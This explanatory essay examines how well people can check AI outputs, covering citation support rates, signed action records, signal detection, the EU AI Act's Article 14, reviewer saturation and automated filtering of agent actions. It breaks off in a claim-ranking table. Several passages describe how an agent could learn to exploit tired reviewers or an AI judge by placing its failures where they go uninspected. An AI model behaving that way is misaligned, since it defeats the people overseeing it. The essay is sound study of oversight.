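# Human limits in checking AI outputs: time, automation bias and fatigue

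## What checking an AI output involves

To check an AI output, a person reviews what an AI system has written, recommended or done, and accepts or rejects it before relying on it. Much of AI governance depends on such checks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the companies behind commercial chatbots disclose that their systems make mistakes and ask users to check important answers. These arrangements protect people only if the person checking notices when an output is wrong, which depends a good deal on what the check requires and how much time they have.

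Suppose the manager of a housing association asks an AI research tool whether to replace the gas boilers in her buildings with heat pumps. The tool returns a report with 20 factual claims, each linked to a source, and her meeting starts in five minutes. To check them all, she has 15 seconds per claim, including the time it takes to open the page. If she spends a minute on each, she can check five and has to trust the other fifteen. Reports from "deep research" agents, which run many web searches and write up a long cited report, can contain many more links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links per question and Google's averaged 113.

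### The steps of a check

One sentence in the manager's report reads: "In field trials, heat pumps cut heating bills by 30%." To check it, she has to notice that it needs checking, find the evidence, read it, compare it with the claim, and decide what to do.

Noticing a claim is harder than it sounds, because many sentences in a report make none. Under the working test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, a sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete fact, result, number, comparison or attribution, but not if it is a transition or a summary of claims that already have citations. The heat-pump sentence clearly needs one. A closing line such as "heat pumps are therefore the cheaper option" would probably count as a summary and so need no citation, although it may claim more than any sentence above it and may be the only line the manager acts on. Appearance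 also misleads people; Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

Then she needs to find the evidence. The link may be dead or lead to a paywall, or the citation may not be next to the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes by research agents, told annotators to look beside the sentence, in earlier sentences and paragraphs, and in the source list at the end. It also warned them that a word search may not find an exact match because the AI may have paraphrased, just as a manager who searches a page for "30%" will not find "nearly a third".

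Once she finds the passage, she still has to understand it. The homes in the trial may have had electric heaters before, while hers have gas boilers. A hurried reader skips that detail, and a reader who does not know the field may see it without grasping why it matters. Comparing the passage with the claim is also hard, because a distorted version of a source often shares most of its words. For example, "up to 30% in the best of four trials" looks much like the claim but means something different.

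Finally, she must decide how much doubt is enough to reject the claim. If she rejects it, she has to find another figure or go into the meeting without one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for human oversight that grew out of a cross-disciplinary seminar. It includes the perceived downsides of errors and of intervening among the factors that shape a reviewer's judgement. It also lists three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the person must detect them and interpret them correctly. The five steps above describe the same process in slightly more detail.

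Because the steps come in sequence, modest failure rates compound. If the manager got each of the five steps right 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, she would complete about 59% (0.9⁵) of her checks correctly. The 90% is invented and real steps are surely not independent, but a check can still be weak even when no single step looks weak.

### What a receipt can answer

A receipt is evidence attached to an AI's claim or action so that a person can check it. Citations, quoted passages, test results and log entries are receipts. For a factual claim, a receipt may help a person check whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true.

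Existence is the easiest to test. Rao and colleagues tried the links from ten models and agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier, and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and concluded that the page had once been real if the archive held a copy. They classed the rest, 3% to 13% of all links, as invented. This classification is approximate, since a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. At these rates, between one and four of the manager's 20 links would be dead.

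The most common problem is that the cited page doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models on 130 research questions and graded each citation on whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the page supported the specific facts in the sentence. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links opened, and for every leading commercial model, more than 80% of pages were on topic. But the cited pages supported only 24% to 77% of claims, depending on the model. Even the best of these models would leave the manager with four or five unsupported claims in 20, most of them with a working link to a page about heat pumps.

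Those support figures deserve some caution. A language model did the grading, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. It scored "uncertain" as a failure, and the method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some sources may have been checked against claims they were not meant to support. The models are also no longer the newest. But the gap between the easy test and the hard one is wide enough that these limitations probably do not explain all of it. The gap also appeared in a second experiment in the same paper. When the researchers raised the number of tool calls that GPT-5.4 could make from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17%, while working links and on-topic pages stayed above 95%, so a reader who only clicked the links and glanced at the headlines would have seen no difference.

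Checking a citation does not establish that the claim is true. Onweller and colleagues call their hardest test "Fact Check", but it only compares the claim with the cited page. If a heat-pump vendor wrote that page, or the trial team miscounted, the claim can match its source and still be false. A true claim may also come with a dead link, so a failed citation check is a reason to look further but does not prove the claim wrong.

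### Signed records of an agent's actions

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, also makes claims about what it has done. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives the example "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". For this claim to hold, the agent must have searched the mailbox, the search must have returned three emails, and the emails must be about the deadline. In Basu's design, the language model only requests the search. Separate software runs it and uses a secret key, which the model cannot access, to sign a record of the tool, input, output and time. If the model then writes "5 emails" and the record shows three, the software flags the mismatch. If the model writes "Alice seems worried", the software can confirm only that there are emails from which someone might infer this.

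In Basu's own test, the system caught 91% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 4% of clean responses. This is a single author's result on artificial cases, and real errors may be subtler. More importantly for a reviewer, a signed record does not show that the tool's data were right or that the agent reasoned validly from them, and Basu places both questions outside the design.

The same limit applies to records of permissions. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a format for recording whether a policy allowed an agent to use a given tool. The proposal is a vendor's draft, not a recognized standard. One of his example records shows the decision "allow" for the tool "deploy". Anyone with the issuer's public key can confirm that the issuer signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record would look just as valid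 if the deployment had taken down the company's website. To protect privacy, Farley also bars issuers from including raw prompts or tool arguments, so a reviewer could not tell from the record alone what the agent deployed.

Genuine records can also mislead as a set. An operator might run an agent five times and keep only the best run. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, address this by signing a list of the expected runs before any of them starts. When they withheld one record out of 30, their checking software returned "inconclusive" on whether the set was complete. They acknowledge that their system cannot detect events that never reached the log or false information that entered it. A signed record proves what someone logged, but a person still has to judge whether the action was wise.

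### The four outcomes of a check

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, so every check ends in one of four ways. In the table, four imaginary reviewers check the same 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Accuracy is the share of a reviewer's 100 decisions that are correct. The detection rate is the share of the 20 wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects.

| Reviewer | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy | Detection rate |
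|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Rejects on strong doubt | 74 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 86% | 60% |
| Rejects on slight doubt | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 100% |

If 20 of 100 AI outputs are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it scores 80% accuracy. A reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 errors but also rejects 16 correct outputs gets the same score. If only two outputs were wrong, accepting everything would score 98%. A reviewer's accuracy may therefore mostly reflect the quality of the AI. The detection rate, which is the share of errors caught, can also mislead because a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Interpreting it requires knowing how many correct outputs the reviewer rejected.

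Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence of a problem she wants before she rejects. With H for the detection rate, F for the share of right outputs rejected, and z for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

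d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The reviewer who rejects on strong doubt has an H of 0.60 and an F of 6/80, or 0.075, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about 0.6. The reviewer who rejects on slight doubt has an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.20, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 again and a c of 0. The two are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones but need different amounts of doubt to reject one. Which reviewer is better depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong output does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, the slight-doubt reviewer causes 56 units of harm and the strong-doubt reviewer causes 86. Rejecting everything, which amounts to having no AI, causes 80, so the strong-doubt reviewer does worse than having no AI despite having the best accuracy in the table.

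In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed a shift of this kind, although their overseers were language models and the result may not carry over to people. As the researchers attached longer accounts of how an answer was produced, the overseers still caught 99% to 100% of planted errors, but the most susceptible one went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96%. Its detection rate alone would not have revealed this change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that two designs for an AI system that advises people can produce the same accuracy and the same rate of agreement while moving the user's evidence threshold.

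Overreliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Neither term specifies a cause. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The manager shows automation bias if she repeats the 30% figure because the report looks competent. If she opens the trial, reads it and misunderstands "up to", she has still overrelied on the AI, but she did look for evidence herself, so a warning against trusting machines would not have helped her much.

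Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output, such as repeating the wrong 30%. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, half the flats might have no room for an outdoor unit, but the report omits this and the manager does not think to ask. The table does not cover this mistake because it counts only the outputs that the AI produced, so she could check all 20 citations perfectly and still make it.

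### Who does the checking

The manager is a user who relies on an output. She knows what the report is for, which helps, but she has to fit checking in around her own work. For an appointed reviewer, oversight is an assigned duty. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role typically goes to experts in the subject, who can judge the output, or to people trained in how AI systems fail. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where an AI tool highlights possible bleeding on brain scans and a senior radiologist audits the resulting diagnoses. They add that one person can be both user and overseer, as when a radiologist uses the tool and overrides it when it is wrong.

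People who use AI agents normally have to check the agent's work while doing their own. An agent may ask its user for permission before it deletes a file or sends a payment. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who has to pursue her own goal while also granting permissions, judging the accuracy and safety of each step, and foreseeing its possible consequences. The need to foresee consequences makes approval different from checking a finished report, because the action hasn't happened yet and there is no record of its effects. Repeated requests also cause approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to them.

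*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three ways a person can oversee an AI agent: "in the loop", approving every decision; "on the loop", monitoring and stepping in on exceptions; and "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Moving from in the loop to on the loop saves a great deal of time, but the person then depends on a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. If that signal fails to flag a bad action, she is likely to make an omission error.

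## Four views of what human checking can achieve

Whether a person should approve every decision an AI system makes or only watch for exceptions depends on how well people check. Regulators, human-factors researchers and AI companies disagree about this. Some trust a named reviewer who has to answer for the result, while others think human attention fails regardless of the rules. A more hopeful group blames poor checking on the time and effort it takes, which designers could reduce. Many companies that build agents would rather have software do most of the checking and leave people a few important decisions. These views overlap, and some of the sharpest critics of human oversight also propose many ways to improve it.

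### An accountable reviewer is a real safeguard

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, and the system recommends rejecting a self-employed electrician because her income halved last year. The loan officer sees in her file that she took six months of maternity leave, which the system had no field for, and approves the loan. Supporters of human oversight have cases like this in mind. The officer noticed what was missing from the data, had the power to act on it, and would have had to explain himself if he was wrong.

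He has a reason to read the file because he may have to explain his decision. An AI system has no job or licence to lose. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that dismissal and liability do not deter AI agents. They want an identifiable party to answer for what each agent does. A named officer also gives the electrician someone to complain to, which she might value even if he caught few errors overall.

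Professions have long held people responsible for the work they sign off. A lawyer who signs a court filing answers for the cases it cites, regardless of who or what found them, and an engineer who approves a drawing answers for the load calculations. People who take this view treat an AI tool's output like a junior colleague's work, which needs checking. AI vendors put a similar duty on users when they tell them to check important answers, and there is a decent argument for doing so. The vendor cannot know whether a claim that heat pumps cut bills by 30% will be used in a casual conversation or a contract for 400 flats, but the housing manager does, so she is better placed to decide how much checking it needs.

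The EU's AI Act turns the idea into law for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for credit assessment. It divides the work between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it (here, the bank). Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

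- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The bank then has to find people who have the competence, training, authority and support listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It could not give the job to a temp who has no power to reverse a refusal. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months in most cases. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

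Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual for a law in naming a psychological effect, automation bias, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness may not change what a busy person does. A provider could perhaps comply by adding a page to the manual, which would do little for an officer with 60 files to clear in a morning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce.

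Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification systems. If such a system matches a face to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors misses 40%, but two such reviewers working independently would both miss only 16%. They would also reject more correct matches. If each rejects 7.5% of them, together they reject about 14%. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the match, or if both find the same lookalike convincing. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where that law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match could do a good deal of harm in those settings.

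None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone systems in fields such as credit, employment and education, which Annex III of the Act covers, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For Annex I, which covers AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. So there is no record yet of how well oversight under Article 14 works.

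Supporters can argue that human review is worth having even if reviewers miss many errors. Article 14 requires oversight aimed at preventing "or minimising" risks, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so the reviewer is one safeguard among several. If the bank's system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and the officer catches 30% of the errors, six applicants get a correct decision that they would not otherwise have had.

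That is true only if he leaves the other recommendations alone. If he also overturns 1% of the 980 correct ones, he adds about ten new errors, and the bank would have made fewer mistakes without him. When a system is usually right, even a modest case for human review depends on the reviewer seldom overriding it for bad reasons. He might still be worth having if the errors he catches are much worse than the ones he adds.

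### Attention cannot carry the load

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As Mitchell and colleagues restate it, the more an automated system can do, the more its human operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

The loan officer shows how this could happen. Before the bank bought its system, he read 30 files a day and could recognise an odd one. After five years of confirming recommendations, he mostly reads the summary. The system handles ordinary applications well but fails on strange ones, and judging those takes skill he used to maintain by working on ordinary ones. A better system would make this worse, because it would fail less often, giving him even less practice, and its remaining failures would probably be harder to spot. Even if he is conscientious,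 he could end up poorly suited to catching them.

Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents make the problem harder, partly because agents produce material faster than a user can read it. To supervise an agent properly, she would have to follow its plan, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its exchanges with other software and whatever it writes. They also argue that people make routine decisions quickly and by rule of thumb, and find it hard to switch to slow, careful reasoning halfway through a task. Approval requests require this switch, often dozens of times a day. Mitchell and colleagues add that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use agents for a long time lose the skills they hand over, and someone who learns a job with an agent may never acquire them.

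They add that a feedback loop could make matters worse over time. Suppose a developer counts every plan that users approve as a success and trains the next version of its agent to produce more like them. Tired users tend to approve plans that are short and confident, so the next version writes shorter and more confident plans, which users read even less carefully. The agent would score well by exploiting a weakness in the people judging it, though the developer never intended this. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its overseer won't inspect might also leave its failures in those parts.

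Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, in a position paper that draws together other people's research. Much of the evidence on lost skills concerns people who use AI to do their work, rather than people who review its output. A senior radiologist who audits AI-assisted diagnoses still looks at scans all day, and may keep her skill at reading them. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is running, and that agents are changing too fast for people's habits to catch up. The point about speed seems right for now, though it would weaken if agents and their interfaces changed more slowly.

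A simpler version of the argument doesn't depend on any loss of skill. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than the people overseeing them can follow. Suppose one employee supervises five coding agents and each asks for approval 24 times an hour. She gets 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each. If a proper review takes two minutes, she can review 30 an hour. She must either leave the other 90 waiting, which defeats the purpose of having agents, or approve them unread. With ten agents, she has 15 seconds per request. Better training might shorten each review a bit, but it won't give her more time.

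Reid and colleagues expect human review to fail in familiar stages. The reviewer stops forming her own picture of the task, repeated requests wear down her scrutiny until she approves by reflex, and eventually she may disengage or lose the skills she needs. They also warn that saturation can begin long before a failure gets through, so a clean record is weak evidence that review is working. Her approvals look the same in the log whether or not she read the requests. They suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the load exceeds it. Most companies will dislike doing this because they bought the agents for their speed. An organisation can test whether oversight has already saturated by planting known errors in the stream of requests and comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what a reviewer catches given enough time.

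If attention is this limited, a rule requiring human oversight might do harm as well as fail to help. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms whom Mitchell and colleagues cite, argues that these rules legitimise tools without making them safe. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy a system that flags claimants for fraud investigation, and critics object that it makes too many mistakes. The agency promises that a caseworker will review every flag. This appears to answer the objection, so the purchase goes ahead. If the caseworker cannot tell correct flags from mistaken ones, the promise has left claimants worse off, because without it the purchase might have failed. The agency can also blame the caseworker who approved the flag when a wrongly flagged family loses its income.

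Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and evaluate it, then submit the plan for democratic review and approval. This differs from Article 14 mainly in timing. Article 14 describes what overseers must be in a position to do, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks of this kind contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Green would require the agency to address that question before using the algorithm in decisions about anyone's benefits.

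His argument does not show that oversight rules always have this effect. Some agencies would buy the tool anyway, and then a caseworker who catches a few errors is better than no caseworker. How much harm the rule does depends on how often agencies buy a tool only because review is promised, which would be hard to measure.

### People check when checking is cheap

A more forgiving view is that people let errors through because they sensibly skip most checks. Checking takes effort, most outputs are fine, and the screen seldom shows which ones are doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues describe and dispute a version of this view, which holds that the problem is mainly one of tooling and that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs will give users what they need.

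A bit of arithmetic makes the case clearer. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on it and c the cost of the check, with L and c both in minutes of the reader's time. The check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

Suppose the housing manager thinks that 5% of the claims in her report are wrong, that a check would reveal 80% of errors, and that repeating a wrong claim in a meeting would lead to 20 minutes of apology and rework. Each check would then save her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds, of that work. If she has to open a link and search a long page for two minutes, she is right to skip the check. If the tool shows the relevant passage next to the claim and she can compare them in 15 seconds, she should check, even though her character and training are the same.

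The same calculation shows why signals of doubt matter. Suppose the tool marks one claim as having a 40% chance of being wrong. Checking it is then worth 6.4 minutes, so even the two-minute hunt is worthwhile. A notice under the chat box that the AI can make mistakes does not help her decide where to start, because it applies equally to all 20 claims. People who hold this view would say that vendors have been asking users to find errors without telling them where to look.

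This diagnosis appeals partly because designers can act on it. Making millions of users more vigilant would be slow and expensive, but a company can put a quoted passage beside a claim for everyone at once. The diagnosis also fits the complaint by Mitchell and colleagues that companies tell users to audit, review and double-check while giving them almost no means to do so. Parts of Article 14 are consistent with it too, since the article requires suitable interface tools as well as capable people.

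If the manager's report will decide a large contract, however, L might be thousands of minutes, and the sum implies that she should check every claim even at two minutes each. People who skip checks when the stakes are that high are either making a mistake or, as is common, not bearing the loss themselves. When a loan officer approves a wrong refusal, the applicant bears most of L while the officer bears all of c. Quoted passages would reduce his checking time, but the bank could also change what he stands to lose, for example by auditing a sample of his decisions or dropping his target for files per hour. The argument about accountability fits this sum, because making people answerable for their checking raises L for them.

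The manager's estimate of p may also be badly wrong. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, cited pages often failed to support the claims, so a reader who assumes p is 5% because the report looks professional will probably check too little. Making checks easier only partly corrects for this.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough. An explanation takes attention to read, can itself be wrong, and may anchor the reader on the AI's answer before she has formed her own. Even short checks add up. Two hundred checks of 15 seconds each take 50 minutes, and the hundredth may get less attention than the first. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. If so, a company that makes its product safer could lose customers to one that doesn't.

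An easy check might also test the wrong thing. If designers make it easy to confirm that a source exists but no easier to judge whether it supports the claim, people might check more and catch few extra errors.

### Machines should do the routine checks

Many developers of AI agents have instead concluded from the same facts that if people cannot review everything, they should stop trying and focus their attention where it matters most.

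Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company made automated checking the default in its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before many of its actions. They approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people click through small requests but still exercise judgement on larger ones. A software classifier now checks each action by default and aims to block any that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. In Anthropic's own study, it caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

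The approval figures support this less firmly than they seem to. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of them. And a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, rather than because she found an error. The rates show that people treat plans and single requests differently, but not how many bad actions got through in either case.

Anthropic's data on how users avoid permission requests may be more informative. It found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. For many users, then, the alternative to an automated check is no check at all, so it would be unfair to compare the automated check with a careful person reading every command. Anthropic has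 an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who adopted the automated mode submitted about 25% more code changes. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Singapore's government framework for AI agents lists four triggers for human review: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. Reid and colleagues propose sorting actions by risk in a similar way. Automated rules would settle minor, reversible actions, and a person would review those that are irreversible, novel or uncertain, or that affect people outside the organisation. An organisation could require frequent approvals at first, then fewer as an agent builds up a good record. For the employee with 120 requests an hour, a filter that settled 95% of them would leave six, so she could spend ten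 minutes on each.

People can stay actively involved when filtering is automated. Anthropic's earlier usage data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each action to monitoring the agent's work overall, which could make better use of their ability to recognize problems.

However, the reviewer can only catch errors that the filter sends her. Suppose it sends her 90% of dangerous actions and she catches 90% of those. Together they catch 81%, far more than a tired reviewer who sees everything and catches 30%. But if the filter sent her only 30% of dangerous actions, even a perfect reviewer could not catch more than 30%, and she would see no sign of a problem. The case for filtering therefore depends on the filter's miss rate, which the reviewer cannot observe. Someone has to measure it by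 checking the actions the filter did not send her.

Research on AI-assisted evaluation also supports the division of labour. Researchers worry about outputs that even experts struggle to judge, such as a long proof or a large software change. They hope a second AI system can find possible flaws for a person to confirm or reject, because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. The housing manager might never notice the "up to" in her source, but if a second system puts that phrase next to the claim, she can decide in a few seconds whether the claim is accurate.

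This works only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge may miss the same errors as the system it evaluates, or be too ready to agree with it. If developers also train the agent on the judge's scores, the agent may learn to produce whatever the judge fails to catch. Mitchell and colleagues fear the same feedback loop with tired human checkers. An AI judge does not tire, but it may make the same mistake every time, and for every user at once.

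It is less clear who would answer for a bad action that the filter approved. Read literally, Article 14 does not rule out automated filtering. It requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system, but it does not require them to approve each output, except in biometric identification. Someone who values accountability could reply that the loan officer cannot explain a refusal he never saw. The bank could still make him responsible for the filter's settings and for auditing a sample of its decisions, but that would not have helped the electrician unless her file happened to be in the sample.

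### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that experiments can settle, or at least narrow down. The most basic is how long a proper check takes. If a competent person can compare a claim with its source in 15 seconds, the duty to check is only tedious. If it takes several minutes, the manager cannot finish checking before her meeting, however conscientious she is, and a law or vendor's notice that assumes she can mostly determines who gets blamed.

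The value of showing evidence with an AI's output depends on how people use it. If they read the evidence once it is close at hand, then the effort of checking looks like a good explanation for why people don't check, and designers can do much to fix the problem. But if people trust a claim merely because it has a citation, adding citations could lead them to accept more errors. The value of uncertainty displays also depends on how people respond. A coloured highlight helps if it falls mostly on wrong outputs and readers check them. It could also persuade readers that everything without a highlight is safe, which would be worse than showing nothing.

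The AI Act and the professions both rely heavily on the competence and training of overseers. This offers less protection than it appears to if experts who know about automation bias still accept wrong outputs at much the same rate as other people. If expertise does help a good deal, the worry about lost skills becomes more pressing, because checking would get worse as those skills declined.

Declining performance over repeated decisions matters most for people who approve agents' actions all day. An accountable reviewer with good tools might do well on her first ten requests and badly on her two-hundredth. If so, a short experiment would make human checking look better than it is at work, and reducing the time and effort each check takes would not fully solve the problem.

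Finally, the views differ on whether anything can repair the loss. Mitchell and colleagues hope to do so by redesigning the reviewer's task, for instance by having her record her own judgement before she sees the AI's, or take regular breaks. Agent developers expect more from automated checks. Either remedy should raise the share of errors that the person and the software together catch, without rejecting so many correct outputs that people find a way to switch it off.

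## How much a person can check in the time available

The housing manager has five minutes to check 20 cited claims, or 15 seconds per claim. That is tight, and whether it is enough depends on how fast people read and how long they need to compare a claim with its source, both of which researchers have measured.

### Reading and checking times

Nobody can check a claim faster than they can read it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pools 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and those reading in a second language are slower. At the average speed, the manager can read a short paragraph of about 60 words in 15 seconds. In five minutes she can read about 1,200 words, so she may not finish the report, let alone open its sources.

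She would scan each source for the relevant passage rather than read it in full. Brysbaert reviews one older estimate that people scan for particular words at 650 words a minute. Even at that speed, a 1,500-word page takes more than two minutes. Using her browser's search box is much faster, but it can miss a paraphrase.

Reading to catch a mistake can be slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes several tests from the last century in which students had to mark the word that spoiled the sense of each paragraph. With primary-school texts, they read about 309 words a minute. In two tests with harder paragraphs, average speeds ranged from 130 to 212 words a minute. Harder prose probably explains much of the drop. But these students had everything they needed in front of them, whereas someone checking a citation also has to find the source.

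Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured checking more directly by asking people to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from a news article. When people had the full article, they took 45.8 seconds on average to make a correct judgement, and the published accuracy and acceptance rates imply that they caught about 74% of the wrong answers. They judged five answers against each article, so they could spread the effort of reading it. The manager's 20 claims may link to 20 different pages, so she would probably be slower.

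Claims that rest on data take longer still. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article about the film industry, the dataset behind it, and a browser extension with an automatic checker, a chatbot, a data table and a chart builder. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. That time includes reading the article, choosing which claims to check and thinking aloud, so the check alone would take less time. The paper also reports an average of 33.6 seconds "on each verdict", but that probably doesn't cover the whole check, since six verdicts at that pace would take less than three and a half minutes of a 24-minute session.

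Even at this pace, participants often missed misleading claims. The researchers had planted six claims in the article and decided in advance whether each was true, misleading or impossible to settle from the data. Participants agreed with the researchers in 42 of 45 verdicts on the true claims but in only 15 of 29 on the misleading ones. Their average confidence across all verdicts was 6.35 out of 7. Most of the errors came from a claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, based on the correct statistic that dramas had the highest average rating. Anyone who charted the ratings would have found the statistic correct and could easily have stopped without questioning the conclusion.

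The participants were comfortable with charts and data, so people with less practice might do worse. People with something at stake might do better, since the researchers had told participants that speed and correctness were not the point of the study. The sample was also small, and the study used a single article. Still, the manager's "up to 30%" has much the same problem as the claim about dramas, and four minutes may not be enough to see what is wrong with it.

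### Five minutes and 20 claims

At 45.8 seconds a check, the manager can check six of her 20 claims in five minutes. Suppose two of the 20 are wrong and she picks her six at random. Her six will include an average of 0.6 wrong claims, and at a 74% detection rate she will catch an average of 0.44. About six times in ten, she will catch neither error.

She will also reject some correct claims. The figures from Irons and colleagues imply that their reviewers rejected about 9% of correct answers. On average, 5.4 of the manager's six claims will be correct, and she will wrongly reject about 0.5 of those. So she would reject slightly more correct claims than incorrect ones, although a mistaken rejection may lose her only a useful figure.

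Checking all 20 claims would take just over 15 minutes and catch about 1.5 of the two errors on average. It is reasonable to ask her to do this if the meeting can wait. If each claim takes four minutes, she can check only one before the meeting, and all 20 would take 80 minutes. Most people who ask an AI to write a report to save time will not spend that long checking it.

There may also be more than two errors in the 20 claims. If four or five claims lacked support, as with the best model that Onweller and colleagues tested, six random checks would catch about one of them, and the manager would take the other three or four into her meeting.

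Random checks tell her something about the report as a whole. If two of her six claims are wrong, she should probably stop relying on the report. If all six pass, that is weaker evidence than it seems. A random six would include none of the wrong claims about 8% of the time if six of the 20 were wrong, and nearly half the time if only two were. She would also overlook some of the errors in the claims she did check.

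The manager could catch more errors by checking faster or by choosing better which claims to check. Participants who saw three retrieved passages instead of the whole article took 33.0 seconds per correct judgement. At that speed she could check nine claims, and if she still caught 74% of the errors in the claims she checked, she would catch 0.67 errors on average. At the slower pace she could check only six claims, but if she always chose six that included both errors, she would catch 1.48 on average. No real method of choosing is that good, but one that is only moderately better than chance could still help her more than a tool that saves 13 seconds a check.

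### Choosing which claims to check

The test for whether a check is worth making, p × d × L > c, treats each claim separately. When time is short, several claims may pass it and the manager still can't check them all. She then needs to know which checks buy the most per minute, so she should rank the claims by

(p × d × L) / c

and work down the list until her time runs out.

The table applies this to five claims from her report. L and c are in minutes of her time, and all the inputs are invented.

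| Claim | p | d | L | c | Expected saving (p × d × L) | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government grant is open to housing associations | 10% | 90% | 300 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
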